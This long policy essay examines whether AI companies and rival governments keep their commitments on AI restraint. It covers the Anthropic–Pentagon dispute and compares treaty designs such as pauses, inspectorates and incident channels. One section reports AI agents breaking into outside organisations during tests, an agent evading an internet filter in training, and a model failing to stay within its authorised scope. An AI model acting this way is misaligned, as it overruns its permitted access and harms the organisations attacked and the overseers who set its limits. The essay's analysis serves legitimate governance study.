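In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract and published a list of applications it pledged not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list. Its revised principles call for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights. An engineer who refused to work on a targeting system could once have cited the list, but would now have to argue that the oversight was inadequate.

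Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a company post why Google had dropped its pledge on weapons work. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use a year earlier. Google was very profitable without weapons work, so the pressure that led it to drop the pledge was far milder than the pressure on a state that fears attack.

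Anthropic promised to limit its own development. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

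This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic had promised to hold back even if its rivals raced, which is the worst outcome for a player in that game. It now promises restraint only when it has a significant lead. Since Anthropic judges whether its lead is significant, outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken the new policy.

### The dispute over military use

The new policy took effect on 24 February. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and defended a usage limit that the company was unwilling to drop.

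American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see how the armed forces used Claude.

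In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

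Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His under secretary, Emil Michael, later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, it is the Pentagon's best argument, because an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval.

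At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

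Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, though Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government's response made the refusal much more expensive than the loss of the agreement alone. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and by the end of July Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted by Reuters. But the designation threatened sales to companies that work for the Pentagon. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it has lost billions of dollars in business.

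### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In March Lin blocked the measures in her case while it continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing, and she made her block permanent. Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat on 2 March, but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

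On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. It accepted that the company might be unable to access Claude after delivery, but held that Anthropic's training of the model could still constrain military operations.

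Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the two incidents the judges had as evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lin had found both unconvincing. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

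Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the law did not allow the government to blacklist a company for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant this one because it has reversed rulings that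 favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts under the law that the appeals court considered. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, including the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

### Who decides once a state claims necessity

Neither court gave a supplier any say over military operations. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI company. The majority in Washington wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The courts disagreed about what the government may do to a company that says no.

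In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's offer to help replace Claude weakens this argument, which would be strong if the armed forces had no alternative.

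Anthropic kept its rule, but the rule may not have constrained how the Pentagon uses AI. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed that agreement's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor. The Pentagon had to start replacing a model whose abilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". That was a real setback, but there is no sign that the Pentagon gave up any use of AI as a result.

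The claim of necessity strongly influenced even judges who had the power to reject it. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's access to AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its September ruling excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic a hearing first, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges cited the outbreak of the Iran war within days of the dispute. Lin tested the government's claim against its internal memorandum, its officials' public statements and Anthropic's evidence about how Claude works. A committee investigating a great power could read the public statements but would probably not get the memorandum.

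If training can make a supplier a security risk because its model might refuse an order in battle, as the majority reasoned, an army will have the same fear about any technical lock that an international body designs. It is more likely to accept a lock if only its own officers have the code, but such a lock would reassure a rival less.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Companies did stop some of their own work later that year, mostly after something had gone wrong. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

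At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which had taken place months earlier. The table shows the pauses that followed these and later discoveries.

| Measure | What led to it | Length | Direct cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped internal work on its Astra model that lacked stronger controls | It could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | From about 7 August | Delayed internal work | Its own assessment |
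| OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Lost training time | Incident |
| Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments | The break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks | Lost testing and training time | Incident |
| OpenAI paused other work in which its most capable models use tools | An agent in training evaded an internet filter on 20 September | No end date | Lost training, testing and use | Incident |
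| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Planned October release dropped | A new product | Its own tests |

The August dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the agent that evaded the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

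None of these accounts attributes a pause to an order from a government or an international body, but the companies had reason to expect outside pressure. A US senator opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already examining the industry.

The August pauses were also short. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of the seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models, so a company could stop for that long without much risk of a Chinese rival overtaking it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest run resumed. By then it had classed the model's hacking ability as critical, the highest level in its safety rules, and responded by restricting who could use that ability.

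OpenAI made a more serious sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked above GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up a release while a competitor was ahead on at least one index. This is evidence against the idea that companies always abandon caution when they compete. But OpenAI would also have been harmed if the new model had caused another break-in, and players in the stag hunt also hold back when their own recklessness is likely to hurt them.

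### Calls for a common pace

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

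Letting in outside evaluators is the easiest of these steps for a company to take alone, because it does not require slowing down. Its value will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whether they can publish without permission. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can establish facts a company might prefer to keep quiet, but METR investigated after the damage was done.

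Coordinating the pace is harder. Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to hold back products, so they would probably need the government's approval. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's essay appeared. Trump rejected the idea, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the reported terms include no cap on training. Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton,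 the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Calls for a common pace had not yet led to a shared limit on development.

### From companies to states

A sceptic could argue that if companies abandon their promises despite having courts and regulators above them, states with no such authority above them will do so even sooner. Companies and states do differ legally in this way. Hugging Face could publicly name its attacker and go to court, and the Federal Trade Commission could demand answers from OpenAI. Companies can also ask their government to impose a rule on all of them, as OpenAI did, but the United States and China have no higher authority to ask.

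Yet Google and Anthropic withdrew promises they had made alone, which is weak evidence about promises rivals make to each other. Governments can exchange such promises without breaking competition law, and they have intelligence agencies to check them. They may also have more time, because a company can lose its customers within months, but if Fearon is right, a country with nuclear weapons can fall behind in AI and still be safe from invasion.

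The summer pauses suggest that an accident can produce restraint where a general warning did not. Governments might react the same way to an accident of their own, but a military laboratory could keep it secret for years. A government might also quickly improve its safeguards and carry on, which is roughly what OpenAI did in August.

The Pentagon is part of a state, so its behaviour is direct evidence of how states act. It refused to let a supplier forbid the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, even though its spokesman had said in February that it wanted neither. But according to Bessent, Trump accepted human involvement in military decisions when he met Xi in Shenzhen. The administration may therefore object less to such a limit than to letting an outsider set it, and a limit agreed with China would at least apply to China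 too.

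## What kinds of AI agreement could hold between rivals

Trump may accept a limit agreed with Xi more readily than one set by an American supplier, but both governments would need reasons to comply. The cases and models discussed so far suggest five tests for an agreement between rivals.

1. Does each party gain from it?
2. Can the others see a violation?
3. Is inspection safe for the state being inspected?
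4. Is there time to respond?
5. Does someone have both the means and the motive to respond?

The less a government could gain by cheating, the less the last four matter. A promise that costs nothing to keep needs few inspectors.

### Why the ozone treaty held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nearly every country joined, and legal production of CFCs has almost ended. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the treaty worked because its terms made joining and complying worthwhile without an outside enforcer. Gan cites Barrett's argument and says the terms of an AI pause should do the same.

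Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, so outsiders lost more trade as more countries joined. Suppose that cutting CFCs leaves a country 4 units worse off, even after counting the benefit to its own people, and that an outsider loses 0.5 units in trade for each member. A country would then do better outside until the treaty had eight members, and every remaining outsider would gain by joining once it had more. To get past this tipping point, the treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

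From 1990 richer members made joining easier for poorer countries by paying the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. In the example, a payment of 2 would halve the tipping point to four members. Chemical companies could also make substitutes at a modest cost. In 1988 the American government estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country cut them.

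Cheating was still possible. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have, and a year later they traced much of the excess to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the violation without entering a Chinese factory, and the delay did other countries no irreparable harm.

A security rivalry lacks most of these advantages. The United States and its allies could refuse advanced chips to countries outside an AI agreement, which might persuade most of the world to join. But they already restrict chip sales to China, so the threat has much less force there. Paying a rival to slow down is awkward too, because the rival could spend the money on weapons.

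The biggest obstacle may be that frontier AI has no ready substitute. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked one. Countries that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators with other chemicals. A government that gave up frontier AI could keep using older models, but it would not feel secure with them if a rival could secretly build something better.

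### An incident channel

The least demanding design only requires rivals to warn each other about accidents, without limiting how they develop or use AI. The current US–China channel has few public rules. A fuller version could borrow from a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet governments promised that their navies would not manoeuvre dangerously around each other's ships. Naval officers met every year to discuss what had gone wrong, and either government could leave the agreement with six months' notice.

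For AI, the two governments might promise to report within 24 hours any system that had escaped its developer's control and reached the other country's networks, and to answer questions about it. They would review compliance only at the yearly meeting, and a government that broke its promise would face no penalty beyond a complaint.

Both states would gain from the channel, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. Its main weakness is that neither could do much if the other stopped answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. China had cut several other military contacts six months earlier because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. So a state is most likely to stop answering during the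 kind of confrontation that makes the channel necessary. The channel is still worth having because it costs almost nothing and most accidents will happen at calmer times.

### A ban on AI authority over nuclear launch

Rivals could also forbid a single use of AI without restricting its development. The obvious candidate is giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, since Biden and Xi have already said that humans should keep that authority. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, suggests building on their statement with an official dialogue about military uses of AI.

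Ideally all nine nuclear-armed states would join the agreement. They would promise that no system could order a launch without a person's decision, and would describe their procedures to each other. A withdrawal clause could follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires three months' notice. A penalty for breaking the promise is harder to find. The other parties could threaten to automate their own weapons in response, but that would endanger them as well.

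Such an agreement does worst on the test of visibility, because violations would be almost impossible to see. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders to its missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Officers in a bunker were supposed to make the final decision. The Soviet government kept the system secret, and a version without the officers would have looked the same from outside.

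Even so, this ban might hold with little inspection, because most leaders want to keep control of the launch decision. But a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they gave an order might see automation as the only way to guarantee retaliation. The ban would therefore be hardest to maintain in the weaker nuclear states.

A large committee may be a poor place to negotiate even this. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that negotiators at the 2026 NPT review conference removed every reference to AI from the draft but still could not agree on a final document.

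### A non-proliferation bargain

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager identify only one multilateral approach with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology. This approach, which they call NPT+, combines a ban on spreading the technology with rules on how states may use it. The ban mainly limits who possesses the technology. States that already have it keep it and together stop others from getting it. Ferguson proposes something similar for models like Mythos.

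If an AI agreement followed the nuclear pattern, the United States and China would refuse to hand over the files of their most capable models. They would sell large numbers of chips only to countries that promised not to build such models themselves, and inspectors would check those countries' data centres. In return, members could use the leaders' models over a network. The leaders could cut off a member's chips and access if it cheated, and a member could withdraw on three months' notice.

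The leaders would have the means and the motive to enforce such an agreement, and they might accept it because they would give up very little. The agreement is weakest on whether other countries would gain. The NPT gave countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. But AI may be much more important to an economy than nuclear power. A country that gave up building its own models would run its banks and hospitals on a service that Washington or Beijing could switch off. India never joined the NPT, partly because it objected to a treaty that allowed only some countries to have the bomb, and it might object to an AI agreement for the same reason.

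China would also have to stop its companies from publishing the files of their best models, as DeepSeek did with R1. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves warn that such a regime may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. The regime would not slow the race between the two leaders, except perhaps by reassuring them that nobody else was about to join it.

### An inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency

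An "IAEA for AI" would be open to every country. Members would declare their large data centres and training runs, meet common safety standards for developing frontier models, and let inspectors check that they comply. The inspectors would report violations to a board of governments, which could refer cases to the UN Security Council. Members could withdraw after giving notice.

The IAEA is a limited precedent for an AI agreement between great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that its inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection, and they exclude their weapons sites. An AI agency built the same way could examine Brazil and South Korea thoroughly while learning little about the United States and China.

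This design is therefore weakest on safe inspection, and cyberweapons make the problem worse. Many cyberweapons depend on a flaw that the target does not know about, so an inspector who lists them could make them useless, whereas counting artillery shells leaves them just as effective. Governments could avoid this problem by letting the agency measure only how much computing a site does, without examining the models. Such an agency would be more useful as part of an agreement between the two leaders than as a substitute for one.

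### A verified pause

Two groups have worked out in detail how the United States and China could jointly limit AI development. Both plans start with locating AI chips, but they differ in how much progress they would allow afterwards.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those of more than 10^22. It would have banned DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. Owners would have to keep chips at a monitored site if together they were more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of full speed, a group just under that limit would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

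The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more with the computing power they are allowed. It bans or controls work on more efficient training, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread training across small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total.

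The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, with a technical body under it. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a violator's project. The technical body might also fit chips with a switch that lets the Council disable them remotely. The restrictions would last until researchers had shown, over several years, that they could make advanced AI safe, which might take decades.

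AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, two rival countries would reach a deal in 2029, keep developing AI under joint rules, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the plan's contributors, explains the checks. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to "whitesites", data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability.

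#### Who gains from a pause

The essay argues that China might agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But Washington is ahead, so it has a reason to refuse. Plan A deals with this by assuming that the American government is unusually wise and that rival governments behave as they normally would. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept it. Dodge and Hochberg would expect Beijing to cheat even if it signed.

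Equal AI capabilities would not guarantee equal power either. In the essay's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties could monitor, so an agreement about training computers would have to expand to cover factories.

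At present, a pause does worst on the test of whether each party gains. It could pass that test, as in a stag hunt, if both governments came to believe that a race would probably end in disaster.

#### How long a pause could last

If they did believe that, time would become the main problem. Gan's example lasts less than 19 months, while Plan A's pause lasts five years. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic because it expects a cheat to have very few chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the pace of research follows the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, such a project would do its own research at about 12% of the country's full pace. The faster cheat in Gan's example is not limited to a small hidden share of its chips.

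The two results are therefore compatible, but the optimistic one depends heavily on the chip count. A government could also expel the auditors and use every chip it had. Its rival would know at once and could do the same, so the danger would depend on which could restart faster.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A also needs "total research transparency", with AI projects no longer keeping their findings secret. This would make violations easier to see, but a hidden project could use everyone else's discoveries to work faster. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real decision procedures, which is a serious gap when the agreed limit is meant to move. If American officials thought the next model was safe and Chinese officials did not, the two governments would need a rule for deciding whether to raise the limit.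 Scher and colleagues provide one by requiring both governments to consent to changes, but this would let either government keep the limit where it was.

### A joint development programme

Governments could instead build the most capable AI together and ban separate efforts to build it. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this an International Monopoly and note that many thinkers favored the same approach for nuclear technology in the 1940s. The United States, China and other members would close their own frontier projects, contribute chips and staff to a shared one, and receive access to its models. A member that kept a rival project would lose that access.

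A joint training programme would need less intrusive monitoring than a cap on training, because any large training run outside the programme would be a violation whatever its purpose. The advisers to Acheson and Lilienthal used the same reasoning about uranium plants. But members would have to give up some sovereignty, and the history of the Baruch Plan suggests that this could end the talks.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that the United States, China and Russia can run a large scientific project together. Its founding agreement barred members from leaving during the first ten years. However, states do not expect fusion power to decide a war, and no member had to close its own fusion laboratories. ITER is also many years late, partly because the members insisted on making different parts of the machine.

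A joint AI programme does worst on the test of whether members would have time to respond if one of them defected. If one member copied the finished model and left, it would have the most capable AI in the world that day, while the others would have spent years dismantling their own projects. The programme could require officials from different countries to unlock the files together, but that would not stop a government that seized a data centre by force.

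### How the designs compare

These ratings are judgments based on the cases and models above. They assume that the agreement includes the United States and China.

| Design | Does each party gain? | Can others see a violation? | Is inspection safe? | Is there time to respond? | Can and will someone respond? | Weakest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes, a little | Often only after the accident | None needed | Not for the first accident | Hardly | Response |
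| Ban on AI nuclear launch | Yes, for most | Almost never | No | Perhaps not, but few want to cheat | Hardly | Visibility |
| Non-proliferation bargain | Leaders yes, others doubtful | Large sites yes, copied models no | Mostly | Yes, unless someone copies a model | Yes, the leaders | Gain |
| Inspectorate | Depends on the limit it checks | Large sites yes | Doubtful for great powers | Depends on the limit | The rival yes, the Security Council no | Safe inspection |
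| Verified pause | Only if both fear a race enough | Large training runs yes | Perhaps, with untested methods | At first, then less | Yes, by resuming | Gain now, time later |
| Joint programme | Doubtful | Large rival projects yes | Better than for a pause | Very little | Weakly, after closing their own projects | Time |

The agreements most likely to last are those that require the least from the two leaders. The incident channel and the launch ban could last even if relations were bad, because neither government would gain much by breaking them. A pause would slow the development of AI, which the other two would not, but it would need much better conditions.

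### A suspected data centre during a confrontation over Taiwan

A crisis would test the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Suppose it has been in force for two years when Chinese ships begin collecting customs duties on goods bound for Taiwan, as Ferguson fears. American satellites then detect a new building on a military base in western China. It gives off about 13 megawatts of heat, as much as 10,000 H100s would produce.

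At 40% of full speed, a run on that many chips would pass the treaty's limit in about three days, but a much larger run of 10^26 operations would take nearly ten months. The violation could be complete before officials in Washington had finished a report on it, while the danger was still months away. The treaty makes it harder to distinguish a violation from an immediate danger, because it presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Officials would have to treat what might be a logistics computer as an attempt to build one.

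If the United States asks for a challenge inspection of a Chinese base and the Executive Council approves it, China must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from other countries can search anyone who leaves in the meantime. But approval requires consensus, and the Council's original members are the United States and China, so China can block the inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. This looks much stronger, although no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A similar rule for AI would need more than two council members, because with only two the accuser could always block the vote to stop an inspection.

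China might refuse an inspection even if the building complied with the agreement, because forces at the same base could be preparing for a war over Taiwan. American officials might want to see the base for that reason. Washington could therefore infer much less from a refusal than it could in peacetime.

A refused inspection can be much weaker evidence of cheating during a confrontation than in a calm year. Suppose Washington first puts the chance that a rival has a hidden data centre at 30%, and that a guilty government would refuse inspection 95% of the time. If an innocent government would refuse only 10% of the time in a calm year, a refusal raises the estimate to about 80%. If it would refuse 70% of the time during a confrontation, the estimate rises only to about 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a crisis can weaken inspection even when every camera and sensor works.

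The penalties would be weaker too. The United States would probably be imposing sanctions over Taiwan already, so it would have fewer new ones left to threaten. Finke argues that without a way to switch off each other's chips, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter most when they expect to keep trading. A government preparing for war has less reason to protect its reputation. Bombing the building could start the war both sides were trying to avoid.

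Resuming training is a safer response. Even if Washington took two months to accept the evidence and another to restart, it would have acted well before the larger run was complete. But if Washington had mistaken a logistics computer for a violation, it would have ended a working treaty in error. The confrontation would also threaten the chip count, since inspectors might have to leave TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

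The two governments could prepare a less intrusive option in advance. China might agree to cut power to the building for 30 days while satellites checked that it had gone cold. Nobody would have to enter the base, and a training run would stop even if the chips stayed where they were. The treaty already requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and it allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. This would not work for a building that the army needed every day, and China might have more than one. But it would give both governments an alternative to accusing each other in the first week.

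### The case for agreeing early

Shaw and colleagues argue for anticipatory arms control, in which governments agree on limits to AI before their armed forces depend on it. Once a company has released a model, or nuclear planners have built it into their work, officials' careers and budgets depend on keeping it.

The three helped organise a conference at Asilomar in California in April 2026, where more than 100 people from governments, AI companies and universities discussed AI and weapons of mass destruction. The organisers later published seven principles, including that AI must not enable attacks on nuclear and biological facilities. They deliberately chose the place where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments. Their self-restraint was impressive, but they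 were not deciding on behalf of rival armies, and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme at the time.

Scher and colleagues also argue for reaching an agreement soon, because inspectors can check whether a data centre is training a new model more easily than they can check what an existing model is doing. If companies train a model that could do dangerous research before then, governments would have to monitor how everyone used it, which would be far more intrusive. Delay also gives governments more time to build secret sites.

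The main objection is that early rules may limit the wrong thing. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as the Collingridge dilemma. If governments act before they understand a technology, their rules may not match its dangers, but if they wait, the technology may already be controlled by people who will not accept rules. SALT I had the first problem, because it limited launchers while both sides added warheads. A cap on training compute could fail similarly if developers found they could make models much more capable by letting them compute for longer when answering questions.

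Early rules can also favour whoever is ahead when governments write them, as a freeze would favour the United States. But critics in Washington can object to Plan A because it would end in a tie. Shaw and colleagues worry more about countries other than the two leaders. They think a process run mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy.

Governments can reduce these problems by making the limits easy to change. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can adjust some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Adjustable limits suit a technology that changes quickly, but a government that liked the original terms would have to trust an official, or its rival, not to make them worse.

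The case for acting early is strongest for limits that would still make sense if the forecasts were wrong. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons will probably look sensible in ten years, but a specific cap on training compute may not.

### What could change each side's interests

A shared disaster could make both governments more willing to accept limits. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Within five months governments had adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 led to a direct line between Washington and Moscow the following June, and a partial ban on nuclear tests two months after that. These agreements came quickly but required only modest sacrifices. *Introducing Plan A* aims for an agreement with larger sacrifices, and argues that governments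 in a crisis adopt whatever plan is ready.

A disaster with AI might make agreement between rivals less likely if they disagreed about its cause. If an American AI system escaped human control and blacked out Shanghai, Chinese leaders might suspect an attack and speed up their own AI programme. A channel for communicating about incidents could help them establish that it was an accident, which could make a larger agreement more likely.

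A change of government can also help, because it can make rivals less sure of each other's intentions, and Vaynman finds that they are more likely to reach agreements when this happens. But a new leader can also end an agreement. Plan A would have to survive at least two American presidential elections before development resumed in 2040, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal after one change of president. Senate approval would not guarantee that Plan A lasted longer, since President Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

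As the American lead over China narrows, the two governments may become most willing to consider a pause at about the time when it is hardest to enforce. While the United States is well ahead, it has more to lose from a tie and more time to respond to Chinese cheating. Finke also suggests that a leader with a large advantage can hold out for conditions that track the real danger, even if they are harder to verify. As China catches up, the United States has less of a lead to protect, and an agreement becomes more attractive to it. But China may then decide that it can win, and in Gan's model, each side also has less time to respond.
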